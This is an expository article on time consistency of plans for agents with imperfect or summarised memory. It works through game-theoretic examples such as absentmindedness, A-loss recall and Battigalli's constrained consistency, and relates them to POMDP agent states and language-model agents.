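# Time consistency of learned AI policies with limited or summarised memory

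## Plans, policies and forgetting

A plan is time-consistent if the agent carrying it out never reaches a point where, by the agent's own goals and beliefs, a different way of continuing would be better. Economists have studied time consistency since the 1950s, mainly in people whose tastes change over time. Game theorists later found that an agent whose goals stay the same can also come to prefer a different plan because it has forgotten part of its past.

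Many AI systems forget in this sense. A language model carries nothing from one call to the next except the text in its context window, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent working for several days produces more text than any fixed window can hold. Reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards, often act on only their last few observations. Most of the vocabulary for describing such agents comes from game theory, and one small example is enough to introduce it.

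### A decision tree in words

An agent sees a fair coin land heads or tails. It can then stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. If it continues, it forgets how the coin landed and must then guess. The payoff is 3 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

The problem can be drawn as a tree whose root has two branches, heads and tails. The toss is a *chance move*, meaning that fixed probabilities determine its outcome. Each branch leads to a *decision point*, where the agent chooses between stopping and going on. Stopping leads to a leaf, an end of the tree with a payoff attached. Going on leads to another decision point, where the agent calls "heads" or "tails", and each call leads to a leaf. The tree has four decision points and six leaves.

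The agent cannot tell the two calling points apart, so they form one *information set*. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explain that the agent knows which information set it has reached but not which point inside it, though it may form a belief about that. All points in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could use the available actions to work out where it is. The coin problem has three information sets: one after seeing heads, one after seeing tails, and one at the call.

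A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each information set; game theorists call it a strategy. No policy here can prescribe "call whatever the coin showed", because the rule would have to treat two points in the same set differently. The *expected payoff* of a policy π weights the payoff u(z) at each leaf z by the probability that π and chance together lead there:

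$$U(\pi)=\sum_{z} P(z\mid \pi)\,u(z)$$

A policy is *ex ante optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected payoff as judged before the first move. With three information sets and two actions at each, the agent has eight deterministic policies.

| After heads | After tails | At the call | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| go on | stop | heads | 2.5 |
| stop | go on | tails | 2.5 |
| stop | stop | either | 2 |
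| go on | go on | either | 1.5 |
| go on | stop | tails | 1 |
| stop | go on | heads | 1 |

The two best policies work because the agent uses its first action to store what it is about to forget. If it goes on only after heads, it can infer from reaching the call that the coin fell heads. An agent with intact memory would do better, earning 3 every time. One that never saw the coin could do no better than stop and take 2.

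The policies in the table are *pure*, meaning that they fix one action for each information set. An agent can also randomise. With a *mixed* policy, it picks a pure policy at random before the start and follows it to the end. With a *behavioural* policy, it randomises at each decision point, independently of earlier draws. Suppose the agent picks each of the two best policies with probability one half. Both earn 2.5, so the mixture does too. This agent goes on half the time after either face, and half its calls are "heads". A behavioural policy with the same frequencies earns only 1.75, because the call no longer always matches the face that came up.

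The mixed policy succeeds only if the agent remembers which pure policy it drew. For that reason, *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) treats behavioural policies as the natural choice for forgetful agents. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behavioural policies achieve the same results when the agent forgets nothing.

### Perfect recall and its absence

An agent has *perfect recall* if it can always tell which information sets it has passed through and what it did at each. Piccione and Rubinstein formalise this with the *experience* of a decision point h, written exp(h), which is the sequence of information sets and actions on the agent's way to h, ending with the set that contains h. Recall is perfect if exp(h) = exp(h′) whenever h and h′ are in the same information set. The coin problem fails this condition at the call, where two points with the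 experiences "saw heads, went on, must call" and "saw tails, went on, must call" are in the same information set.

An agent can have perfect recall without knowing everything. In the version where the agent never sees the coin, it decides whether to go on and then calls. Its experience is the same at both calling points, since in either case it saw nothing and went on. It doesn't know how the coin landed, but it hasn't forgotten anything.

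An agent without perfect recall has *imperfect recall*, and it can forget its own actions as well as facts. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) describe a player, Bob, who must submit a move for a coin game in advance and confirm it on the day. He forfeits if the two do not match, but he cannot remember what he submitted. If he always chose heads, he would avoid the forfeit but be easy to beat.

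In another of their examples, Bob's coin starts heads up and he may turn it over. If he leaves it, he sees heads again, cannot tell whether he has already made his choice, and decides a second time. This is called *absentmindedness*, which means that one run can pass through the same information set more than once. A simpler case shows how absentmindedness affects policies. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it presses a button once and then leaves, and 0 if it leaves at once or presses twice. It cannot tell whether it has already pressed. Both pure policies earn 0, because "press" leads to two presses and "leave" to none. An agent that decides by tossing a fair coin at each visit earns 1 with probability ¼, by pressing once and then leaving.

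Piccione and Rubinstein use a payoff of this kind to prove a result that goes back to John Isbell in 1957. Some pure policy always does at least as well as any behavioural one unless the decision problem involves absentmindedness, in which case randomising afresh at each decision is strictly better for some payoffs. The driver in their best-known example, who cannot tell two motorway exits apart, is also absentminded.

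A step counter is enough to prevent it. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) covers only "timeable" games, in which, roughly, every player knows how many actions have gone before, so no path meets the same information set twice. The counter does not restore anything else the agent has forgotten. The coin-caller knows that it is at its second decision but still cannot recall the coin. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite a result by Klaus Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three independent requirements: never forgetting what one did, never forgetting what one knew, and keeping past, present and future distinct. Bob, with his advance move, violates the first requirement, the coin-caller violates the second, and the button-presser violates the third.

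### Where forgetting comes from

An agent can have imperfect recall without a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who pictures every intersection perfectly but still cannot work out that he is at the seventeenth. They also discuss Isbell's interpretation, in which the "agent" is an organisation whose members share interests and act at different times. If the members cannot talk to each other, or if their instructions have to stay simple, the organisation behaves like one forgetful person. The same is true of copies of a language model that work on one task in separate contexts.

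Designers sometimes want an agent to forget. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. People will tell it about their health more readily if it deletes what it learned about those it turns down. In safety testing, evaluators who try out an agent in simulation want it to be unable to tell the simulation from the real world, so it must also not remember whether it has been in a simulation before. Schlegel and Sun see commercial uses, such as a buyer's AI agent that could inspect a piece of information and then provably forget it if the buyer declines to pay, with secure hardware to enforce the deletion.

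One obvious remedy is to write things down. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such outside aids from their analysis, but this limits its generality less than it seems to, because an agent that can keep notes faces a different decision problem, with smaller information sets and with writing a note among its actions.

### The same ideas in machine learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning model this situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In Sinha and Mahajan's *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), the environment has a state $S_t$ at each step $t$, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an *observation* $Y_t$, takes an action $A_t$ and collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. The state and the action also determine the probabilities of the next state and the next observation. The *history* is everything the agent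 has seen and done so far, $H_t=(Y_1,\dots,Y_t,A_1,\dots,A_{t-1})$. A policy's payoff is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

Histories grow with every step, so practical agents compress them. The compressed memory is the *agent state* $Z_t$, which the agent updates from its last value, the new observation and the last action:

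$$Z_{t+1}=\phi(Z_t,\,Y_{t+1},\,A_t)$$

The policy then chooses an action from $Z_t$ alone. A window of the last few observations and actions is perhaps the simplest example.

The update rule maps each history to one agent state, and the policy must respond in the same way to all histories that share a state, just as a player must at all points in an information set. Kovarik and Lisy (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, construct information sets for a player without memory by grouping all points of the game that produce the same current observation. The same construction works with the agent state in place of the observation. Suppose that in the coin problem the agent state holds only the latest observation, which is "heads" or "tails" before the first choice and "call now" afterwards. The two calling points are then in the same information set. If the update rule also keeps the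 face of the coin in the agent state, that set splits in two and the best attainable payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.

Some compressions, known as information states, lose nothing that matters for the reward. Sinha and Mahajan observe that with any other compression, the agent lacks perfect recall and the standard methods for finding a best policy no longer apply directly. The agent can also be absentminded if it uses the same rule at every step, because a run can return to an agent state it has already visited, and the agent cannot tell the visits apart. If its rule can vary with the time step, it is not absentminded, because its information set is in effect the pair of time and agent state, and no run reaches the same pair twice.

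Sinha and Mahajan's results fit this reading. They show that deterministic policies do as well as randomising ones when the rule may change from step to step, but randomising can do better when a single rule is fixed for all steps. In one of their examples, with three hidden states, two actions, no informative observations and a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule takes one of the actions with probability about 0.39.

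### Constant goals, changing memory

The more familiar inconsistency can arise instead when the weight a person gives to a pleasure depends on how far off it is. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who chooses the best consumption plan today will follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected, and answered that in general they will not. Suppose someone gives full weight to a payoff today, a weight of 0.5 to one tomorrow and 0.45 to one the day after. Given a choice between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after, this person plans to wait, since 6.75 beats 5. A day later the comparison is 10 against 7.5, and the person takes the 10. Strotz showed that the conflict vanishes only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that a delay of t carries the weight $k^t$ for some constant k. A person whose weights fall differently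 must either bind their future self or choose a plan that takes later disobedience into account.

The usual POMDP objective discounts at a constant rate, so a learning agent that pursues it with full memory avoids the kind of inconsistency Strotz described. The coin problem has no discounting, so a right call is worth 3 both before and after the toss. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that in their examples, too, preferences over outcomes stay fixed, yet the agent's judgement of its plan can change.

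Suppose the agent has settled on one of its two best policies, which is to go on after heads and call heads, but stop after tails. The coin lands tails. Stopping yields 2, while going on and calling tails would yield 3. The agent knows now that the coin shows tails, but it will have forgotten by the time of the call, and if it then follows the original plan and says "heads", it gets nothing. Going on is therefore an improvement only if the agent can rewrite the rest of its plan from where it stands. An agent with perfect recall never has this problem, because its ex ante optimal policy remains optimal throughout. For an agent that forgets, the plan that was best at the start may not stay best when the agent reconsiders it along the way.

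## What it means for a plan to be time consistent

Whether the agent in the coin problem has a better plan after tails depends on how much control it has over its later call. Game theorists have made different assumptions about this control, and each assumption leads to a different test of whether a plan is time consistent.

### The standard definition

Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches by following it, no other policy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. To compare policies at an information set X, the agent needs a belief μ(h | X) about which point h of the set it is at. The policy π is time consistent if, for every X that π reaches with positive probability and every alternative policy π′,

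$$\sum_{h\in X}\mu(h\mid X)\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,\pi)\,u(z)\;\ge\;\sum_{h\in X}\mu(h\mid X)\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,\pi')\,u(z)$$

Here P(z | h, π) is the probability that a run ends at leaf z if the agent is at h and follows π from there. The left side is what the agent expects from keeping its plan, and the right side is what it expects from switching to π′. Both sides use the same belief, which comes from the original plan: μ(h | X) is the probability that π leads to h, divided by the probability that π leads to X. (For an absentminded agent, theorists disagree about the right belief.)

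The alternative π′ may differ from π at X and at any later information set, so the criterion assumes that the agent at X can commit to a whole new course of action. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that this makes the criterion very strong. They add that an agent that knows it may revise its plan again later would be naive to expect the commitment to hold.

### Why the question rarely comes up with perfect recall

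If the agent has perfect recall, a policy is time consistent exactly when it is ex ante optimal. To see why, write V(π | X) for the left side of the inequality and split the expected payoff of π into runs that miss X and runs that pass through it:

$$U(\pi)=\sum_{z\ \text{not after}\ X}P(z\mid\pi)\,u(z)\;+\;P(X\mid\pi)\,V(\pi\mid X)$$

Suppose policy π reaches X half the time, and switching to another policy π′ from there would raise the expected payoff by 3. An agent that used π′ after X and π everywhere else would raise its overall expected payoff by 1.5, so π was not optimal. This argument holds only if the agent can combine the two policies in this way. With perfect recall it always can, because an information set that contains one point after X contains only points after X.

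Conversely, if an agent has perfect recall, a plan that is best from each possible first decision is also best overall. This is because the agent recognises its first decision as its first, and nothing it does affects which first decision it faces.

Both halves can fail when the agent forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the converse can fail using a problem like the following, though the payoffs here are only illustrative. An agent visits two rooms in random order, and in either room it cannot tell whether it has already been in the other. It gets 2 for cashing out in the first room it enters, 0 for cashing out in the second, and 1.5 for walking through both. The best plan is to cash out in whichever room it is in, because it then always stops in the first and gets 2. Suppose it has instead planned to walk through both. In each room it then thinks it equally likely that this is the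 first or the second it has entered, so the expected payoff from cashing out is only ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. No other policy has an expected payoff above 1.5 either, so the inferior plan is time consistent. The definition compares policies only at information sets, and this agent never reaches one where it knows it is at the start.

### A best plan that fails

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, adapts one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples. An agent can stop immediately for a payoff of 3, or play. If it plays, it sees the result of a fair chance move, either *l* or *r*. It can then exit for 2 or go down. If it goes down, it forgets the result and has to guess it. Guessing Left after *l* pays 5, guessing Right after *r* pays 6, and a wrong guess pays nothing.

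The best plan is to play, exit after *l*, go down after *r*, and guess Right. Its expected payoff is ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. If the chance move is *l*, the player gets 2 by exiting as planned, but would get 5 by going down and guessing Left. The best plan is therefore not time consistent by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition.

This problem has no time-consistent plan. The agent's first choice, whether to play, forms its own information set, where the agent compares complete plans. Only the plan worth 4 passes the test there, and it fails the test after *l*.

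The splicing argument fails because the gain that the agent sees after *l* comes from a combination of actions that its memory rules out. Guessing Left after *l* and Right after *r* would earn 5.5 on average, but no policy achieves this, since the two guessing points lie in one information set.

### Battigalli's objection and the weaker test

Battigalli finds the verdict against the best plan hard to make sense of. He argues that an agent with a plan will believe it has followed the plan unless it sees evidence otherwise. The plan also leads to the guess, so an agent that has to guess sees no such evidence, concludes that the chance move was *r*, and guesses Right. If it went down after *l*, hoping to guess Left, it would still guess Right and get nothing. To succeed, it would need a way to change its later beliefs. Battigalli says that a model should then include this ability explicitly,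 which would make it a different decision problem.

He finds the point even more compelling for a team. Suppose one player makes all the earlier choices and a second player makes the guess. After *l*, the first player cannot announce a change of plan, so the second player would take a move down as a sign that the outcome was *r*.

Battigalli therefore restricts what the agent may change when it reconsiders. At an information set X, the agent may change its action, but it must expect to follow the original plan at every other information set that the plan can reach. It may choose new actions at information sets that the plan would never reach, because arriving there shows that something has changed. A policy is *constrained time consistent* if no revision of this kind has a higher expected payoff than the original plan.

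Two policies are equivalent if they give every run the same probability, so they can differ only in situations that neither reaches. Let V(a, π′ | X) be the expected payoff from taking action a at X and then following π′. Then π is constrained time consistent if V(π | X) ≥ V(a, π′ | X) for every X that π reaches, every action a available there, and every π′ equivalent to π.

Applied to each deterministic plan in the example, the test gives these results:

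| Plan | Expected payoff | Improvement that the test allows |
|---|---|---|
| play; exit after *l*, go down after *r*; guess Right | 4 | none |
| play; go down after *l*, exit after *r*; guess Left | 3.5 | none |
| stop at once | 3 | play and follow the best plan, for 4 |
| play; go down after either; guess Right | 3 | exit after *l*, for 2 instead of 0 |
| play; go down after either; guess Left | 2.5 | exit after *r*, for 2 instead of 0 |
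| play; exit after either | 2 | go down after *l* and guess Left, for 5 instead of 2 |
| play; exit after *l*, go down after *r*; guess Left | 1 | guess Right, for 6 instead of 0 |
| play; go down after *l*, exit after *r*; guess Right | 1 | guess Left, for 5 instead of 0 |

The best plan now passes the test, and Battigalli proves that every optimal policy is constrained time consistent. He also proves that his test is equivalent to the standard one under perfect recall. An agent that remembers deviating from the old plan then reaches only information sets that the old plan never reaches, so the restriction rules out none of its options.

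The test also passes an inferior plan, worth 3.5. An agent following that plan goes down only after *l*, so when it has to guess, it is sure of *l* and says Left. Going down after *r* would earn nothing if the agent will then say Left, and saying Right would earn nothing if it goes down only after *l*. The agent could reach the plan worth 4 only by changing all three actions together, but the test checks one reached information set at a time. Even at the very start, where the agent could in principle reconsider the whole problem, it may compare playing only with stopping, and playing is worth 3.5 while stopping is worth 3.

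Stopping at once is worth almost as much, but it fails for a related reason. That plan reaches none of the later information sets, so an agent reconsidering it may choose freely at all of them. Battigalli shows more generally that if an agent knows it is at the start and can end the problem immediately, a plan to do so passes only if it is optimal.

### Treating each information set as a separate self

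An idea related to Battigalli's test goes back to Strotz, who suggested treating a person whose tastes change as a series of selves, each of whom controls only what the person does at one moment. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the corresponding construction for forgetful agents. Each information set becomes a separate player, all the players receive the agent's payoff, and a plan is acceptable if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own action. With perfect recall, this construction yields the same behaviour as ordinary optimisation, provided that the players also act sensibly at information sets the plan does not reach. For absentminded agents, Piccione and Rubinstein also define a modified version in which each visit to an information set counts as a separate decision.

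Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3 shows how this equivalence can fail. The agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and then chooses left or right again. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse a problem with the same structure, in which going right twice gives a payoff of 2, going left twice gives 1, and a mismatch gives 0. Going right twice is the best plan, and it is an equilibrium among the selves. Going left twice is also an equilibrium, because the first self expects the second to go left, the second believes the first went left, and neither can do better by switching alone. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the loss can be arbitrarily large, because going left twice remains an equilibrium however high the payoff for going right twice.

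The standard definition gives a better answer here. An agent that can commit to a new plan will switch from left-left to right-right at the first choice, so only the best plan is time consistent. This agent forgets only its own earlier action, and the problem satisfies A-loss recall, the condition that anything forgotten can be traced to such an action. In Battigalli's example, the agent forgets a chance move, and assuming that it can commit to a new plan causes problems.

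In his chapter *Modeling Limited Memory* (1998), Rubinstein doubts that treating an agent as separate selves is a general remedy. He finds it ridiculous for a theory not to distinguish left-left from the superior right-right. He accepts the analysis for an agent that really cannot control its later behaviour, since that agent is in effect several players. He sees no principle of rationality that requires it in other cases, and he would treat someone as a single player if they regard their present and future actions as under their own control.

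Constrained time consistency is somewhat more demanding than the separate-selves test. Battigalli proves that a policy is constrained time consistent exactly when every policy equivalent to it is an equilibrium among the selves. The two tests can differ when a plan leaves some selves idle. In one of his examples, the agent can stop and receive 8, or go left or right and then choose again without remembering which way it went. Going right and then making the matching choice yields 9, the best available. The second choice also includes a third option, which suits a self that does not know what the first one did. Stopping can be an equilibrium among separate selves, because the first fears that the second will not know which way it went and will take the third option. The plan to stop fails Battigalli's test, because the second self acts only if the plan has changed, and the first may hope that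 the second will work out the new plan.

How reasonable that hope is depends on the payoffs. If a successful trip to the left pays less than the 8 from stopping, no sensible agent would have gone left, so the second self can infer that the first went right. If it pays between 8 and 9, Battigalli is less confident in the inference, although going right is still the only optimal plan. In both cases, he finds the inference more plausible when one person makes both decisions than when two people with a common interest make them.

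### Choosing a policy once, in advance

Another approach drops the assumption that the agent replans along the way. In game theory, a *sequential equilibrium* is a set of policies and beliefs under which each player's policy is best at all their information sets, including those that play never reaches. The definition was designed for perfect recall. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) has players choose their policies before the game begins and then remain committed to them. The chosen policy should stay optimal at later information sets, but only compared with policies that an agent with that memory could carry out.

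Their main example uses the problem that Battigalli adapted, without its opening choice. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees the move. Stopping gives a payoff of 2. If the agent goes on, it forgets the move and must name it. A correct answer gives 3 after left and 4 after right, while a wrong answer gives −6 after left and −2 after right. The best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and answer "right", for an expected payoff of 3. Going on only after left and answering "left" has an expected payoff of 2.5.

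The definition depends on what it means for one information set to come after another. Halpern and Pass say that a set Y comes after X only if every point in Y has a point of X before it. When the agent considers a new policy at X, the switch takes effect only at X and at the sets that come after it. The answering set does not come after "saw left", since one of its two points lies on the other branch. An agent that has seen left can therefore consider going on, but it would still answer "right" and lose 6, so switching does not improve on the best plan.

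The mirror-image plan also passes, so Halpern and Pass allow switches at several information sets at once. Together, "saw left" and "saw right" precede every point in the answering set. An agent that considers switching at both can exchange the mirror-image plan for the best one, which rules out the mirror-image plan. Their final definition requires that no switch at any collection of information sets raises the expected payoff. One such collection contains all the agent's information sets, so with a single agent every policy that passes is ex ante optimal. Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that meets this definition, provided that players may also choose at random among behavioural policies before the game starts.

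In Battigalli's example, this definition rejects the plan worth 3.5 because everything comes after the choice to play or stop, so the agent can replace the entire plan at that point. It accepts the plan worth 4. The definition agrees with ex ante optimality partly by design, since it excludes exactly the switches that made the best plan look bad. Halpern and Pass defend the exclusion from the standpoint of someone choosing in advance, who must weigh a better answer after left against a worse one after right. They concede that an agent that has already seen left has no obvious reason to care about what happens after right.

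A second model covers agents that do reconsider. At each decision point, a chance move gives the agent a small probability of reconsidering, and an agent that changes its policy then remembers the change. This splits the information set where the agent answers. An agent that reconsiders after left can continue and answer "left" for a payoff of 3, while one that cannot reconsider stops as planned. Both actions belong to a single optimal policy for the enlarged game. The apparent inconsistency arose because the agent was given a memory of its new plan, but its information sets were still drawn as if it had no such memory.

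### Which definition fits which agent

The choice between these definitions depends on what an agent can pass on to its later self. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to Battigalli and other critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) agree that Battigalli's test suits a team whose members communicate poorly. But they object that an agent may be able to pass on an order even when it cannot pass on the information behind it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire. Likewise, a person may forget the details of a long report but remember what they decided to do about it.

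The standard definition is natural for agents that can commit their later selves to a new plan. But an order to a later self also carries information. A later self that finds the instruction "guess Left" can infer that the chance move was *l*, so it can tell the two guessing points apart. In Battigalli's example, an agent that can leave itself instructions should plan from the beginning to go down after either outcome and leave the right instruction. That plan yields 5.5 and is time consistent. An agent that can't leave itself instructions can't obtain the gain it sees after *l*, but its failure of the standard test still shows that it would benefit from being able to do so.

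Modelling a player as separate selves suits agents that control only their present action. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) consider this approach particularly relevant to organisations whose members share a goal but cannot coordinate. They consider it less suitable when a player has more control over future actions, and they place Battigalli's test between the two extremes.

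For AI agents and teams, Tewolde and colleagues favour measuring the value of any change from the start of the problem, even if the agent can alter only its current action. If an agent makes a mistake at a point it reaches with probability ε, a loss of 1 measured from that point is a loss of only ε measured from the start. For an agent that is not absentminded, the same action is best under both measures at any information set it reaches with positive probability, because the measures differ there only by a constant factor. The best action can differ at sets the agent never reaches, since actions there do not affect the value measured from the start. Measuring from the start therefore requires no belief about how the agent arrived at such a set.

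All these tests also assume that the agent remembers its original plan. Rubinstein notes that the standard model does not specify whether it does. An agent with perfect recall does not need to remember its plan, because it can work out the best policy again at each step. Halpern and Pass point out that a forgetful agent cannot safely do this when several policies are equally good. In the coin problem, two policies tie for best, and an agent that will not remember which one it chose would do better to stop regardless of what the coin shows.

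A trained policy whose parameters stay fixed during use does not face this difficulty, because the parameters preserve the choice between equally good policies. It fits Halpern and Pass's description of a policy chosen once and then carried out. A language-model agent that decides afresh at each call, using a summary of its past, is closer to a series of separate decision-makers. If it can write its new plan into the summary, it can also pass instructions to later calls.

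## Which kinds of forgetting leave a plan consistent

If an agent has perfect recall, its best plan stays best over time. The same is true of some agents that forget, depending on which parts of the past they lose. For the standard definition of time consistency, game theorists know exactly which kinds of forgetting leave a plan consistent.

### Three conditions on memory

Perfect recall is the most demanding condition. An agent that has to guess the result of a coin toss it never saw can still have perfect recall. An agent that goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again lacks it, because different actions lead to the two points in its second information set.

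The left-or-right agent has forgotten only what it did. At its second choice it still knows that it has already faced the first. This is *occurrence memory*, a condition due to Okada: the agent may forget its actions but not its observations. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, states it in terms of paths through the tree. Write v ≺ x if the path to the decision point x passes through the information set v. For any two points x and y in the same information set, occurrence memory requires that

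$$v\prec x\;\Rightarrow\;v\prec y$$

A problem adapted from Kline's paper, with payoffs that reproduce his results, violates this condition. An agent chooses between a long road and a short one. The long road passes a checkpoint, where the agent can stop for a payoff of 2 or go on. Both roads end at a final choice between L and R, and by then the agent has forgotten which road it took and whether it saw a checkpoint. After the long road, L yields 3 and R yields 0. After the short road, L yields 0 and R yields 4. Because only the long road passes the checkpoint, the agent has forgotten an observation as well as an action.

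It could recover the observation, though, if it remembered which road it chose. Kaneko and Kline (1995), in *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall*, introduced a condition that allows this kind of forgetting, *A-loss recall*. Write v ≺_c x if the path to x passes through v and the agent takes action c there. For any two points x and y in the same information set, A-loss recall requires that

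$$v\prec_c x\;\Rightarrow\;v\prec_c y\ \text{ or }\ \big(w\prec_d x \text{ and } w\prec_e y \text{ for some } w \text{ and some } d\neq e\big)$$

In words, the agent did and saw everything on the way to y that it did and saw on the way to x, unless it acted differently somewhere along the two paths. The road problem satisfies this condition, with the choice of road as w.

If a fair coin picks the road instead, the agent is just as forgetful at the final choice, but A-loss recall fails because no action of its own separates the two paths. The coin-caller from the start and the agent that visits two rooms in random order fail the condition in the same way.

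Each of the three conditions implies the next. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) point out in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that A-loss recall in turn rules out absentmindedness.

### How the splicing argument can survive forgetting

Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2 is the first general result of this type. They proved that a policy is ex ante optimal exactly when it is time consistent, given two assumptions. The first is that the agent is not absentminded. The second is that if a chance move separates the paths to two points in one information set, both paths pass through the same information sets. The second assumption does not restrict paths that the agent's own choice separates, so the result covers both the left-or-right problem and the road problem in which the agent picks the road.

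The proof that an optimal policy π is time consistent is by contradiction. If π weren't time consistent, the agent would gain at some information set X by switching to another policy π′. As with perfect recall, the proof combines the two policies, using π′ from X onwards and π elsewhere. But the combined policy may now require different actions at two points in the same information set Y, if only one of those points comes after X.

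Piccione and Rubinstein therefore split every such set in two, as if the agent could tell whether it had passed X. In this altered problem, the agent can follow the combined plan, which does better than π. Because there is no absentmindedness, some pure plan f does at least as well as the combined plan.

The last step is to show that the agent can follow f without the extra information. Suppose f could lead to both halves of Y. A pure plan takes a single action at each decision point, so only a chance move could have separated the two paths. But one path passes through X and the other does not, which contradicts the assumption about chance moves. So f reaches at most one half of any split set, and the agent can use f's action for that half throughout the set. The resulting policy for the original problem beats π, which is impossible if π was optimal.

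In Battigalli's example, this last step fails, because the best plan after splitting the guessing set reaches both halves and guesses differently in each.

Conversely, a time-consistent policy is optimal under the two assumptions. The proof is much the same as with perfect recall, because the assumptions guarantee that an information set containing a possible first decision contains only first decisions. The argument doesn't apply to the two-room problem, because each room can come first or second.

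### The exact boundary

Piccione and Rubinstein's condition is slightly stricter than necessary. Suppose someone tosses a coin out of the agent's sight before the agent chooses its road. The toss is a chance move that separates some paths that pass the checkpoint from some that don't, so the condition fails, although the agent has forgotten nothing new. A-loss recall still holds because the agent's choice of road also separates those paths.

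Kline showed in *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) that an agent's optimal policies and its time-consistent ones are the same, whatever the payoffs, if and only if its memory satisfies A-loss recall. Since every finite problem has an optimal policy, A-loss recall also guarantees at least one time-consistent policy, which Battigalli's example lacks.

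A-loss recall is enough because the agent can use its plan to infer what it has forgotten. For example, an agent that planned to take the short road, and now faces the final choice, can infer that it took the short road. In his dissertation, *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, Kline describes such an agent as able to play "as-if" it had perfect recall, and shows that an agent without A-loss recall cannot. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, prove a version of this for pure plans. Under A-loss recall, an agent following a pure plan can reach two points in the same information set only if it takes the same sequence of actions to reach both. Restoring its memory would therefore give it no new pure plans, and its best expected payoff would stay the same. In the coin problem, restoring the memory of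 the toss does raise the agent's best expected payoff.

The inference works only if the agent remembers its plan and did not randomise. An agent that chose its road by tossing a private coin, and forgot the result, could not tell from its policy which road it had taken. When the agent faces only chance and no other players, it loses nothing by avoiding randomisation, since some deterministic plan is always optimal.

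The other half of Kline's theorem concerns only some payoffs, because A-loss recall depends only on the tree and its information sets. When A-loss recall fails without absentmindedness, a single plan can lead to either of two points in one information set, with an earlier information set on the path to only one of them. Payoffs that reward different actions at the two points can then give the agent a reason to deviate from its plan at the earlier information set, while other payoffs make the lost information irrelevant.

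In the coin problem, where a correct call gives a reward of 3, the agent forgets the same amount whatever the reward for stopping, but that reward determines whether a time-consistent policy exists. If it is less than 3, then after seeing either face the agent would prefer to continue and call that face. No policy gets both calls right, so no policy is time consistent. If the reward for stopping is 3 or more, the agent can stop, and the optimal and time-consistent policies coincide.

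Kline's theorem also assumes that the agent can revise all the rest of its plan. If the left-or-right agent controls only its current action, it can still get stuck on the inferior plan even though it has A-loss recall.

### Best at every stage, but not best overall

Kline's 2005 paper uses a variant of the road problem to show how much the two standards can differ. A fair coin toss determines the road, and R after the short road now yields 2 instead of 4. The agent has four pure plans.

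| At the checkpoint | At the final choice | Expected payoff | Improvement the agent would see at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | R | 2 | go on and choose L, for 3 instead of 2 |
| go on | L | 1.5 | none |
| stop | L | 1 | go on and choose L, for 3 instead of 2 |
| go on | R | 1 | choose L, for 3 instead of 0 |

The plan to go on and choose L is also consistent at the final choice. An agent following it is equally likely to arrive there by either road, so L has an expected value of 1.5 and R only 1. This is the only time-consistent plan, but its expected value of 1.5 is lower than the 2 from stopping and choosing R.

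At the checkpoint, the agent counts a gain of 1 from changing its plan but ignores the loss of 2 that the new final choice would cause on the short road, because it knows it is on the long one. Before the coin toss, the change has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. Because the coin toss comes first, the agent has no information set at which it would make that calculation. Čermák and colleagues give another example without A-loss recall, in which a plan made of the best action at each information set earns 2, while the best plan earns (5 − ε)/2.

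Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, attribute the problem to the definition. They argue that game theorists designed the standard concepts for players with perfect recall and never meant them to apply unchanged to forgetful ones. In their alternative, an agent may change its actions at any collection of information sets, but it must judge the change knowing only that it has reached at least one of them. In Kline's example, every run reaches the checkpoint or the final choice. An agent considering a change at both therefore keeps its original plan, which is worth 2, over the alternative, which is worth 1.5. If it changes only its action at the checkpoint, it goes on, chooses R as planned and gets nothing.

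This gives the right answer for an agent that chooses its policy in advance. Much as Halpern and Pass do, it prevents the agent from using what it knows at the checkpoint to change the final choice. But an agent that can bind its later self, which is the kind Kline's theorem describes, would still abandon the better plan once it saw the checkpoint.

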